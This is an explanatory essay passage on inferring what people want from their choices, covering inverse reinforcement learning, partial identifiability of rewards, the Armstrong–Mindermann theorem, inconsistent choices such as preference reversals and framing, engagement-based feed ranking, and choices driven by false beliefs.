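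In a common method, the designer lists features of the actions, such as distance or time spent in traffic, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The machine starts with a guess at the weights, computes how a noisy chooser with those weights would behave, and compares the resulting feature totals with the real person's. If the simulated driver spends too long in traffic, the machine increases the penalty for traffic and tries again. When the totals match, the weights are also the ones that make the observed behaviour most likely. Rawat and Rust report that this method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes taken by Pittsburgh taxi drivers in data held back for testing. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

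Developers use the same choice model when they train language models on human comparisons. They fit a reward function that makes people's choices between answers likely, then train the language model to produce answers with a high fitted reward. In a variant called direct preference optimisation, they adjust the language model to the comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. Smart and colleagues also trace this variant to revealed preference theory.

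### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, meaning that no other behaviour would collect more reward. But every behaviour is optimal under a reward function that is zero everywhere, because all behaviours then collect the same reward. If a machine's only test were whether a reward function made Mira's behaviour optimal, it could infer that she wants nothing. So they had to add a criterion for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring a reward function under which the observed behaviour collects much more reward than any alternative.

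The noisy-choice model rules out the zero function for Mira, since it predicts crisps and fruit equally often in the long run. It doesn't make the answer unique, however. Let $\Phi$ be any function that attaches a number, a *potential*, to each state, with zero for states where the episode ends. Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that changing the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

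never changes which behaviour is optimal.

Suppose Mira can walk to a friend's house directly or by way of a bakery. The three states are her starting point, the bakery and the friend's house. Set $\gamma = 1$, so that later rewards count in full, and give the bakery a potential of 5 and the other two states a potential of 0.

| Step | Reward $r$ | Added term | Reward $r'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to bakery | −1 | 5 − 0 | 4 |
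| Bakery to friend | 3 | 0 − 5 | −2 |
| Home to friend | 1 | 0 − 0 | 1 |

Under both reward functions the bakery route is worth 2 and the direct route 1, so Mira goes by the bakery. Under $r$ she finds the detour a nuisance but likes arriving with a cake, while under $r'$ she loves going to the bakery but dislikes moving on to her friend's. The bakery's potential cancels because she gains 5 on the way in and loses 5 on the way out. If home also had a potential, both routes would lose the same amount. Noisy choices depend only on differences in value, so the probability of each route stays the same too.

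More data from the same surroundings would not separate the two. For noisy choosers, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that all reward functions producing the same behaviour differ from the true one only by a shift of this kind, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite lists of states and actions. Random outcomes add further ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that when an action can lead to several states at random, behaviour depends only on the average reward. If Mira buys a raffle ticket, the machine can learn what the ticket is worth to her, but not how she divides that worth between winning and losing.

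Skalse and colleagues call a reward function *partially identifiable* when several candidates fit even unlimited data, and they work out exactly which candidates remain for different kinds of evidence. Perfectly optimal behaviour leaves more candidates than noisy behaviour does. Noisy comparisons can also be more informative than flawless ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the options are. The two evenings when Mira chose fruit helped show how strongly she prefers crisps. If she had taken crisps all ten times, the best-fitting gap would have been infinite. But her mistakes provide this extra information only if they follow the noisy-choice formula, and Skalse and colleagues doubt that people's mistakes follow it exactly.

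Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the machine is for. If it only has to plan Mira's walks in the same town, $r$ and $r'$ are equally good, though they can lead to different plans once conditions change. Watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can remove most of the ambiguity. Economists more often fix one reward by assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction readers in which the researchers assumed that giving up on the story is worth zero and measured everything else relative to that. They warn that such an assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong one can still give a model that fits the behaviour perfectly. In their extreme example, the reward for each action is just the logarithm of how often the person takes it, which fits perfectly but makes all of her habits appear rewarding in themselves.

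### Choices between options that cannot be compared

Utility and reward functions also both represent the value of an option as a number. Of two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a person who takes an option once must either prefer it or be indifferent. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a third possibility, that neither option is better but they aren't equal either. A student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre found this when he had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother.

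Philosophers tell the two cases apart with the small improvement test, in which they imagine one option made slightly better, say by letting the student contribute a little more to the war. If the options had been equal, he would now prefer the improved one, since anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. If he still has no preference, the options were not equal, and Wang calls them *incommensurable*. A minority of philosophers hold that one option is better, or that the two are equal, and that the student can't tell which. Wang disagrees but doesn't argue the point.

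Wang notes that revealed preference theory cannot represent such cases, because it assumes that preferences are complete. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same observation about reward functions. The noisy-choice model will still fit the student's behaviour. If he faced the decision many times and went each way about half the time, the machine would estimate a gap of zero, and if the improvement barely shifted the proportions, it would estimate that the improvement was worth very little to him. It would then treat the decision as a coin toss, which is fine for Wang's example of a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona but seems wrong for the student. People often settle hard choices by deliberating until they form a new preference, and in those cases a machine is mistaken if it treats the final choice as evidence of a preference they had before deliberating.

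### Splitting behaviour into wants and errors

So far the designer has supplied the choice procedure. But real people do not err at random. They forget things, plan badly, hold false beliefs and give in to temptation, often in the same way each time, so it would be better if the machine could learn the choice procedure from behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot settle it. (Armstrong is the author of the three-step model of extrapolation.)

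They make the problem as easy as possible for the machine by letting it know exactly what the person would do in every state. Call this behaviour $\pi$. A choice procedure $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and turns it into behaviour, so a pair $(p, R)$ fits the person if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For every behaviour $\pi$ and every reward function, there is a choice procedure that produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. To prove this, let $p$ be the procedure that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Mira's snack choices are therefore compatible with her wanting only to see penguins, if she is bad enough at pursuing that goal.

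Suppose that Mira takes crisps after a working day and fruit after a day off, and that this rule accounts for all ten evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three splits that work for any behaviour whatever:

| Choice procedure | Reward function | What the machine should give her |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the option with the highest reward | 1 for the snack she takes, 0 for the other | The snack she takes |
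| Always takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 for the snack she takes, 0 for the other | The snack she leaves |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |

People who know Mira would suggest other splits. Perhaps she wants fruit every evening and gives in to crisps when she is tired, or perhaps she wants crisps every evening and eats fruit on her days off because her mother is visiting. All of these predict the same choices over the ten evenings, but they imply different instructions for the machine.

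The minimiser in the second row is a case of something more general. Take any split $(p, R)$, however sensible. Define $-p$ as the procedure that does with a reward function what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

and the reversed pair $(-p, -R)$ fits just as well as the original. The noisy-choice formula shows this directly, since changing the sign of both $\beta$ and $u$ leaves $\beta u$ as it was. The evenings that made the machine almost certain that Mira prefers crisps would make it just as certain that she prefers fruit if it assumed a negative $\beta$.

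Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result to show how large a machine's loss could be, where loss is the difference between the reward it collects and the most it could have collected. If any reward function might be the right one, then whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible. Observing a person in many environments reduces the usual kind of ambiguity, but it need not reduce this kind, because the machine in the theorem already knows what the person would do in every environment.

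### Preferring the simplest split

Scientists face a similar problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule, Occam's razor, favours the strange splits instead of ruling them out. They measure the complexity $K$ of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Start from the simplest pair that fits, $(p^*, R^*)$. A few extra lines of code will apply $p^*$ to $R^*$ and so produce the behaviour $\pi$. A few more will turn $\pi$ into any row of the table above. For the fixed habit, for instance, the program outputs "always do $\pi$" together with a reward of zero. Therefore

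$$K(\text{fixed habit}, 0) \leq K(p^*, R^*) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra code, and the same holds for the maximiser and the minimiser. All three are within a few lines of the simplest explanation there is. Reversing a pair also takes very little code, so $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ are about equally complex. Simplicity can't even tell the machine whether Mira's true reward function or its exact opposite is the one to satisfy.

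The proof assumes that the programming language can express these conversions briefly. Ordinary languages can, but somebody could invent one in which the sensible split is a single character and everything else is extremely long, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would rule this out. The proof also assumes that the person's action depends only on her current state and involves no chance, although a designer can include her history in the state. These simplifications mostly make the machine's task easier, so they are not an obvious weakness in the result.

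The argument also depends on the sensible split being noticeably more complex than the strange ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. Their main reason is that a sensible split contains a lot of information about people's errors. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible split has to specify how large this effect is for each person and product, and count it as an error. The strange splits leave this information out, because in them Mira either makes no mistakes or makes the worst possible one every time. People also disagree about what counts as an error, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found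 one.

### Replies to the theorem

One reply to the conjecture is that human behaviour is itself enormously complex, and the shortest program that produces it might work by computing what the person wants and then how she goes about getting it. The sensible split would then add no length, and a machine that took the shortest program would find it. This may be true, and the reasons for the conjecture don't rule it out, since they show that the sensible split is complex but not that the behaviour is any simpler. But the proved part of the argument would still imply that the strange splits need only a few more lines, so the machine would be choosing what to do with Mira's life based on a difference in length that might disappear in another programming language.

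Another reply is that the argument proves too much. Any good theory in physics can be given a pointless twist and a second twist that cancels it, with little change in length, and since physicists don't worry about this, designers needn't either. But a twisted theory does a physicist little harm, because it makes the same predictions. The household machine acts on the reward function alone, so two splits with identical predictions can lead to opposite actions. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a similar distinction, saying that people attribute preferences in order to satisfy them, not to predict behaviour better. Even outside ethics, it is unclear why simplicity should guide action. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that simplicity's relevance to policy choices is "not evident".

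Readers have also proposed other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the fixed habit runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the choice procedure and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three rows of the table. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could then treat the person as acting from habit in half of all situations and as a perfect maximiser in the other half, which splits the complexity as evenly as required but is no more sensible than the rows it replaces.

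Looking inside the person is more promising. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and would lose only if Bob held both remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want money and expect, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and expect, from his manner, that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, somebody could read the code to see whether it calls when the estimated chance of winning is above or below one half. This works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

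People infer one another's preferences every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that they did not get these from observation alone. They call these assumptions *normative assumptions* and think a machine may need only a few simple ones. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as showing that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour alone. This is right if "alone" means without any assumption about how people choose, but every practical method makes such an assumption. For example, the noisy-choice model with a positive $\beta$ is already a normative assumption.

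Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions under which inferences based on the standard choice procedures remain correct when real behaviour departs from those procedures. They expect every model of human choice to contain some error, even models that account for known human mistakes. They report experiments from 2021 in which assuming the wrong choice procedure led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the assumed procedures became more realistic. This is encouraging for designers who can measure how people err. However, designers cannot detect a wrong assumption from the output alone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the method still returns a well-defined reward function when the assumed choice procedure is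 wrong, though that function may not be the person's own.

Beliefs are also part of the choice procedure, and a machine has to infer them from the same behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies AI agents and finds that their behaviour does not uniquely determine their goals or their model of the world. People's beliefs also change with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers somebody who starts out choosing badly and improves until her choices are on average almost as good as possible. In general, a machine can infer only which action she most prefers in each state, not how she ranks the others. It can estimate the whole reward function if it assumes noisy choice, but someone who fit that assumption perfectly would have to know the exact value of every option, which a learner does not. Without that assumption, the machine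 could learn which snack Mira prefers after a working day, but not how strongly she prefers it, so it could not tell how much extra to pay for it.

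## Inconsistent choices

When the machine fits the noisy-choice model to Mira's evenings, it assumes that she has one ranking of crisps and fruit and departs from it by chance. She chose fruit in all four of her Sunday orders but passes it over on most evenings, which doesn't fit that assumption well.

A person's choices are *inconsistent* when no single ranking places every option she chose above the options she turned down for it. Almost everyone is inconsistent by this standard, because people waver, and Mira is inconsistent on her evening choices alone. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) used a looser standard, under which a person prefers $x$ to $y$ if she chooses $x$ more than half the time. Wavering alone is then not inconsistent, and Mira prefers crisps in the evening. Psychologists have found several ways to make even these preferences conflict.

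### Cycles, reversals and frames

Tversky showed that a sensible-looking rule can lead a person into a cycle of preferences. An employer wants the brightest candidate but knows IQ scores are unreliable, so she ignores gaps of three points or less and goes by experience. Ann has an IQ of 120 and the most experience, Ben has 122 and less experience, and Cara has 124 and the least. The employer takes Ann over Ben and Ben over Cara. But Cara is four points ahead of Ann, so the employer takes Cara over Ann.

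Tversky tested whether people choose like this with five gambles, running in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 (gamble e). He showed the chances as the black part of a disc, without numbers, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. From 18 Harvard students he picked the eight who seemed most likely to cycle, and over five weeks each of them chose 20 times between every pair. Six of the eight cycled, and for five of them the pattern was too strong to be explained by chance. One student took a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but took e over a 85% of the time. Somebody who charged this student a cent for each swap could keep bringing him back to the gamble he started with, a few cents poorer each time, for as long as he kept agreeing.

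These results are less secure than their fame suggests. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders Tversky's data along with those of more than 20 other studies, and argues that there is not yet unambiguous evidence of cycles. One difficulty is that a person who has a ranking on every occasion can still appear to cycle if the ranking changes. Any single ranking can agree with at most four of the five steps in the student's circle, so if only his ranking changed, the five proportions should add up to no more than 4. They add up to 4.1, but with only 20 choices per pair, the excess could easily be due to chance. This makes little difference for the household machine, because a changing ranking doesn't give it a fixed target either.

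Reversals between choosing and pricing are much better established. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets and, about an hour later, to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In a typical pair, one bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Of the students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Only 29 ever made the opposite reversal.

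The students weren't simply indifferent between the bets, since they rated the strength of their preferences at about 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 4, and just as high for the pairs on which they reversed. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount to be won and adjusting it downwards for the risk, so a large prize pulls the price up. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a further experiment, 14 students played for real money after long instructions and several chances to reconsider. They still made the predicted reversal on 32% of pairs and the opposite reversal on 5%. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect with real payments and other controls in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), but it persisted. A machine would give these people the safer bet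 if it learned from their choices, but the riskier one if it learned from their prices.

Framing changes how options are described without changing the options themselves. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to choose between two government programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students read that under the first programme 400 people would die, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

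Each student saw only one version, so nobody visibly contradicted himself, but a shift of 50 points means that about half of such students would choose the certain programme under one wording and reject it under the other. A second problem showed inconsistency in individual students' choices. 150 students each chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most of them (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they refused give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the combined gambles to 86 other students, all of them chose the better one.

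Mira's conflict is closest to the last kind, a reversal over time. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested nearly the same situation with 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack in a week's time and asked them to choose between healthy options (apples and bananas) and unhealthy ones (chocolate bars, nuts and paprika crisps). A week later they came back, pretended to have no record of the first choice, and let everyone choose again. Each of the two visits took place either straight after lunch or late in the afternoon, when people were hungry, which gave four groups of 50.

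| When choosing ahead | When eating | Chose healthy in advance | Of these, switched to unhealthy | Switched from unhealthy to healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 11 | 82% | 5% |
| Full | Hungry | 23 | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Full | 28 | 69% | 0% |
| Full | Full | 37 | 62% | 8% |

About 70 of the 99 people who had planned on fruit switched away from it, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to it. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to the extra weight people give to immediate rewards. Suppose fruit is worth 25 when eaten and 200 later, crisps are worth 100 when eaten and 100 later, and a person counts everything that isn't immediate at half its value. With the snacks in front of her, crisps are worth 100 + 50 = 150 and fruit 25 + 100 = 125, so she takes the crisps. A week earlier, none of these rewards is immediate, so she halves them all. Crisps are then worth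 100 and fruit 112.5, so she orders fruit.

Appetite also affected the choices. People who were hungry when they planned ahead chose fewer healthy snacks, even for a time when they would be full. Mira's Sunday orders may likewise depend on whether she places them before or after lunch, which is a reason to doubt that they are the considered ones. But appetite can't explain the whole conflict, because people who were equally hungry or equally full on both occasions also switched.

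### How economists measure inconsistency

A designer needs to know whether people's choices conflict and how badly. The shopper whose purchases of tea and coffee broke the weak axiom bought bundle $x$ for £6 when $y$ cost £5, and later bought $y$ for £9 when $x$ cost £8.

Afriat's theorem also turns the search for such conflicts into arithmetic. Let $x_i$ be the bundle a person buys on occasion $i$, and $p_i$ the prices. A utility function fits her record exactly when there are numbers $u_i$ and positive numbers $\lambda_i$ such that, for every pair of occasions $i$ and $j$,

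$$u_j \leq u_i + \lambda_i\,(p_i \cdot x_j - p_i \cdot x_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility of the bundle she bought on occasion $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is roughly what an extra pound was worth to her at the time. If $x_j$ was cheaper than what she bought, the bracket is negative, and $x_j$ must have a lower utility. For the shopper, the first purchase requires

$$u_y \leq u_x + \lambda_1(5 - 6) = u_x - \lambda_1,$$

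and the later one requires

$$u_x \leq u_y + \lambda_2(8 - 9) = u_y - \lambda_2.$$

Adding the two gives $0 \leq -\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$, which is impossible because $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both positive, so no utility function fits her purchases. A computer can run the same check on a long record by testing whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution.

The check gives a yes or a no, and a single slip is enough for a no. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index, which measures how much of a person's budget an observer has to ignore before the conflicts disappear. Choose a number $e$ between 0 and 1, and count her as revealing a preference for $x_i$ over $x_j$ only if

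$$e\,(p_i \cdot x_i) \geq p_i \cdot x_j.$$

With $e = 1$ this is the ordinary condition. Lowering $e$ excludes comparisons in which the rejected bundle would have saved her only a little. The index is the value of $e$ at which the last conflict disappears as $e$ is lowered from 1. The shopper's later purchase reveals a preference for $y$ only while $9e \geq 8$, so her index is 8/9, or about 0.89. She spent £9 in a week when £8 would have bought the bundle she had earlier seemed to prefer, so she wasted about 11% of her money.

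Ordinary people do about as well as this shopper. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, had 1,182 Dutch adults from a representative panel make 25 choices each. In each round, they divided points between two accounts, and a point in one account usually cost more than a point in the other. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be chosen. The average index was 0.881. In an earlier experiment with students and staff at Berkeley, it was 0.954, even though those subjects made 50 choices each and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

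Among households with similar incomes, education and jobs, an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the index measures skill at making decisions. If they are right, at least some inconsistency comes from error rather than unusual tastes, and a machine would be justified in correcting some of it. But the correlation could also arise because wealth makes people more careful with this kind of task.

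A perfect score doesn't guarantee good choices either. A subject who puts every point into the same account in every round scores exactly 1, although in many rounds she is filling the more expensive account when the two are equally likely to pay. To check for this, Choi and colleagues added to each record a copy with the two accounts swapped, which turns any such choice into a conflict. The average score fell to 0.733. The index also doesn't show which choice was the mistake. The shopper may prefer $x$ and have made the mistake in the later week, or she may prefer $y$ and have made it in the first. Her score would be 8/9 in both cases.

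### Pooling Mira's evenings and Sundays

Mira's snacks have no prices, so the efficiency index doesn't apply to them. But the machine can still ask what happens if it treats all her choices as evidence of one preference. Over ten evenings and four Sundays she took crisps eight times and fruit six times. The noisy-choice model then gives a scaled utility gap of

$$g = \ln\frac{8}{6} = \ln\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.29$$

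in favour of crisps, compared with 1.39 for the evenings alone.

This number implies that she takes crisps 57% of the time on both evenings and Sundays, but she took them on 80% of evenings and never on a Sunday. If the pooled estimate were right, the probability of her choosing fruit on all four Sundays would have been about 3%. Fitting the evenings and Sundays separately makes her whole record about 95 times as probable as the pooled model does.

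The pooled estimate also depends on how often the machine observed each kind of choice. Three more Sundays like the first four would bring the count to nine to eight in favour of fruit and reverse the estimate, even though nothing about Mira had changed. If the machine asked her to plan every day, it would estimate that she strongly prefers fruit.

Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen defend a version of pooling in *Learning a decision maker's utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (2004). Earlier methods required a utility function that explained all of a person's choices. When the choices conflicted, the only such function might be a trivial one, such as one that gives every outcome the same value. Nielsen and Jensen treat conflicting choices as random deviations from a true utility function. They give one algorithm for a complete record of choices and another that updates as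 new choices arrive, which also suits people whose preferences change. In their tests, both algorithms came close to the true function after very few observations.

This works if the errors are random, because random errors cancel out as the record grows. The Amsterdam snack choices provide a test. Suppose somebody has a fixed taste and takes the unhealthy snack with probability $q$ on any occasion. She picks fruit first and crisps later with probability $(1-q)\,q$, and crisps first and fruit later with probability $q\,(1-q)$. These are equal, whatever her taste and however careless she is. Among 200 such people, roughly as many should switch one way as the other, but about 70 switched from fruit to crisps and about 5 from crisps to fruit.

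When errors lean in one direction, more data makes the machine more confident in a wrong estimate. Correcting for the errors requires knowing which way they lean, and the Amsterdam record doesn't show this. Perhaps the employees wanted fruit and gave in to temptation, or perhaps they wanted chocolate all along and chose fruit for next week because they didn't have to give anything up yet. A designer could let the person's own judgement decide between these explanations, or set the conflicting choices aside, but she can't find the answer by averaging them.

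### Good reasons for choosing inconsistently

Some choices that look inconsistent are sensible. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do. Suppose a guest wants as much cake as possible but thinks it greedy to take the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. Offered a small, a medium and a large one, she takes the medium one. She has the same aim both times, but her choices break the weak axiom because she chose the small slice over the medium one from the first menu and the medium over the small from the second.

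In another of Sen's examples, someone you hardly know invites you to tea, and you accept. If the same acquaintance had invited you to choose between tea and cocaine, you might well have stayed at home. Both menus include tea and staying at home, but the offer of cocaine on the second gives you information about your host.

Cases like these may be common in ordinary households. Suppose that on both evenings when Mira took fruit, she was politely leaving the last packet of crisps for her flatmate. The noisy-choice model treats those choices as two slips, or at best as a sign that her taste for crisps is moderate. A machine that missed her politeness would misjudge how much she likes crisps.

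Describing the options more finely removes the inconsistency. "The last packet of crisps" and "a packet of crisps when there are others" become different options, as do a medium slice that is the largest on the plate and one that isn't. Mira can then rank an ordinary packet above fruit and fruit above the last packet, and a single ranking fits all ten evenings. The machine also learns something true about her. The same method works for her Sunday choices if "crisps tonight" and "crisps in next week's shopping" count as different options.

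If the machine labels every option with its date and menu, no option ever appears twice, so any record of choices is consistent, even that of Tversky's student. But the machine then learns nothing it can apply to later choices. A preference for "crisps on the third of March", for example, has no bearing on what to buy on the fourth.

There has to be a limit on which differences make two outcomes distinct. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome suggested counting outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. That seems to sort several of the cases correctly. It is reasonable to care whether you are taking the last packet, but not whether somebody says that 200 people out of 600 will live or that 400 will die, so the framing experiment still shows a real inconsistency. It is harder to say whether the fact that a snack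 is available now is a reason to want it more. The limit depends on a judgement about what is worth caring about, which the designer has to supply because the record of choices doesn't contain it.

### Systems that learn from inconsistent users

Social media companies already run very large-scale systems that infer what people want from what they do. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for two minutes. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model such a system mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). The platform in their model tries to make its users better off, but it observes only their engagement, and users sometimes choose in the moment what they don't actually want.

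In a simplified example with invented numbers, Mira opens a video app to watch three clips that she will be glad to have seen, each worth 2 to her. Any further clip wastes time that she values at 1, but after the third clip and each one that follows, there is some chance that the app hooks her into watching another. If the chance is 50%, she watches one extra clip on average and the session is worth 6 − 1 = 5. The company then tunes the app to raise the chance to 80%. She now watches four extra clips on average and the session is worth only 2 to her, but the company sees her average rise from four clips to seven, so it raises the chance to 90%. That would mean nine extra clips and a session worth −3, so Mira deletes the app. In the model by Kleinberg and his colleagues, engagement likewise climbs steadily until users abruptly go "cold turkey".

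More engagement can be a good sign. If the company had left the chance at 50% and added a fourth clip worth watching, Mira would have watched five clips instead of four, and the session would have been worth 7. Both changes raise engagement. Telling them apart requires knowing what kind of content the company is moving towards, which the total time she spends doesn't show.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected, for each, the first ten posts the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about each post, in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like it. The table gives the effect of the ranking compared with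 the chronological list, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the posts | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so judged by their behaviour, users preferred it. When asked, they liked its selection only very slightly better than the chronological one, and they liked its political posts less. The gap between what people do and what they say they want is real, at least for politics, but modest. There is no evidence here that users on the whole disliked what the ranking gave them. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in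 general, and answering a survey about twenty posts in a row is quite different from scrolling.

Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each user, containing the ten posts out of roughly twenty that the user said they most wanted. It had less anger and less partisan material than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the improvement came from dropping posts by the other side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in Twitter's ranking. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate, so a system based on their considered answers would still satisfy it. They add that the small pool of posts may have contained few civil ones from the other side.

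In a more recent field study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) identified the basic human values expressed in posts from the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and examined which of those values the ranking amplified. They attribute the mismatch between people's feeds and their self-stated values to tensions in the users' own engagement. If they are right, the mismatch would remain even if a company predicted engagement perfectly, because users engage with posts that conflict with the values they profess.

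## Choices that do not show what the chooser wants

Suppose Mira had instead chosen crisps on all ten evenings and all four Sundays. She would rather have fruit, but she avoids it because she believes it gives her a rash, which actually comes from her washing powder. Because her choices never conflict, the noisy-choice model would estimate her preference for crisps to be as strong as the model allows.

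A choice is *non-truthful* if it doesn't show how the chooser really ranks the options. The chooser need not be deceiving anybody, and Mira isn't. Non-truthfulness also differs from inconsistency. Someone whose tastes change from day to day may choose inconsistently even though every choice shows what she wants at the time. Mira's fourteen choices of crisps are consistent, but the machine draws the wrong conclusion from them. Observing her for more evenings wouldn't help, because the same belief would lead her to choose crisps again. People also choose non-truthfully because others are watching, because they want to influence what a machine does next, or because they are trying to teach it.

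### Petrol, wasabi and poker

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams thought the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although his belief would explain why he did. As with Fred and the empty box, a machine could infer what the man prefers only if it knew what he thought was in the bottle.

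Philosophers of economics use cases like this to argue against the view that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. If it were, anyone who knew the choices would know the preferences. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes eating spoonfuls of wasabi would probably be wrong about what he does next. This difficulty doesn't arise for Samuelson's shoppers because models of consumer choice usually assume that people are right about what they are buying. Players in a game cannot all be so well informed, because what each should do depends on what she expects the others to do. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, took such games as a vivid illustration of the problem and recommended that economists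 abandon the notion of revealed preference.

Alice, the poker player in the paper by Armstrong and Mindermann, is in a game of this kind. She calls Bob's bet either because she wants money and expects to win, or because she wants to seduce him and expects to lose. In *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, Armstrong sets out all four combinations of what she might want and expect. (The example is Xavier O'Rourke's.)

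| | Expects to win the hand | Expects to lose the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

The symmetry is easy to see in a simplified version. Let $p$ be the probability Alice gives to Bob having the better hand, and suppose that by calling she wins or loses the same sum $m$, compared with folding. Let $w$ be 1 if she wants money and −1 if she wants to lose it to Bob. Calling is then worth

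$$w\,[(1-p)\,m - p\,m] = w\,m\,(1-2p).$$

Changing the sign of $w$ and replacing $p$ with $1-p$ leaves this number unchanged. Her decision therefore rules out half of the table but doesn't show what she wants.

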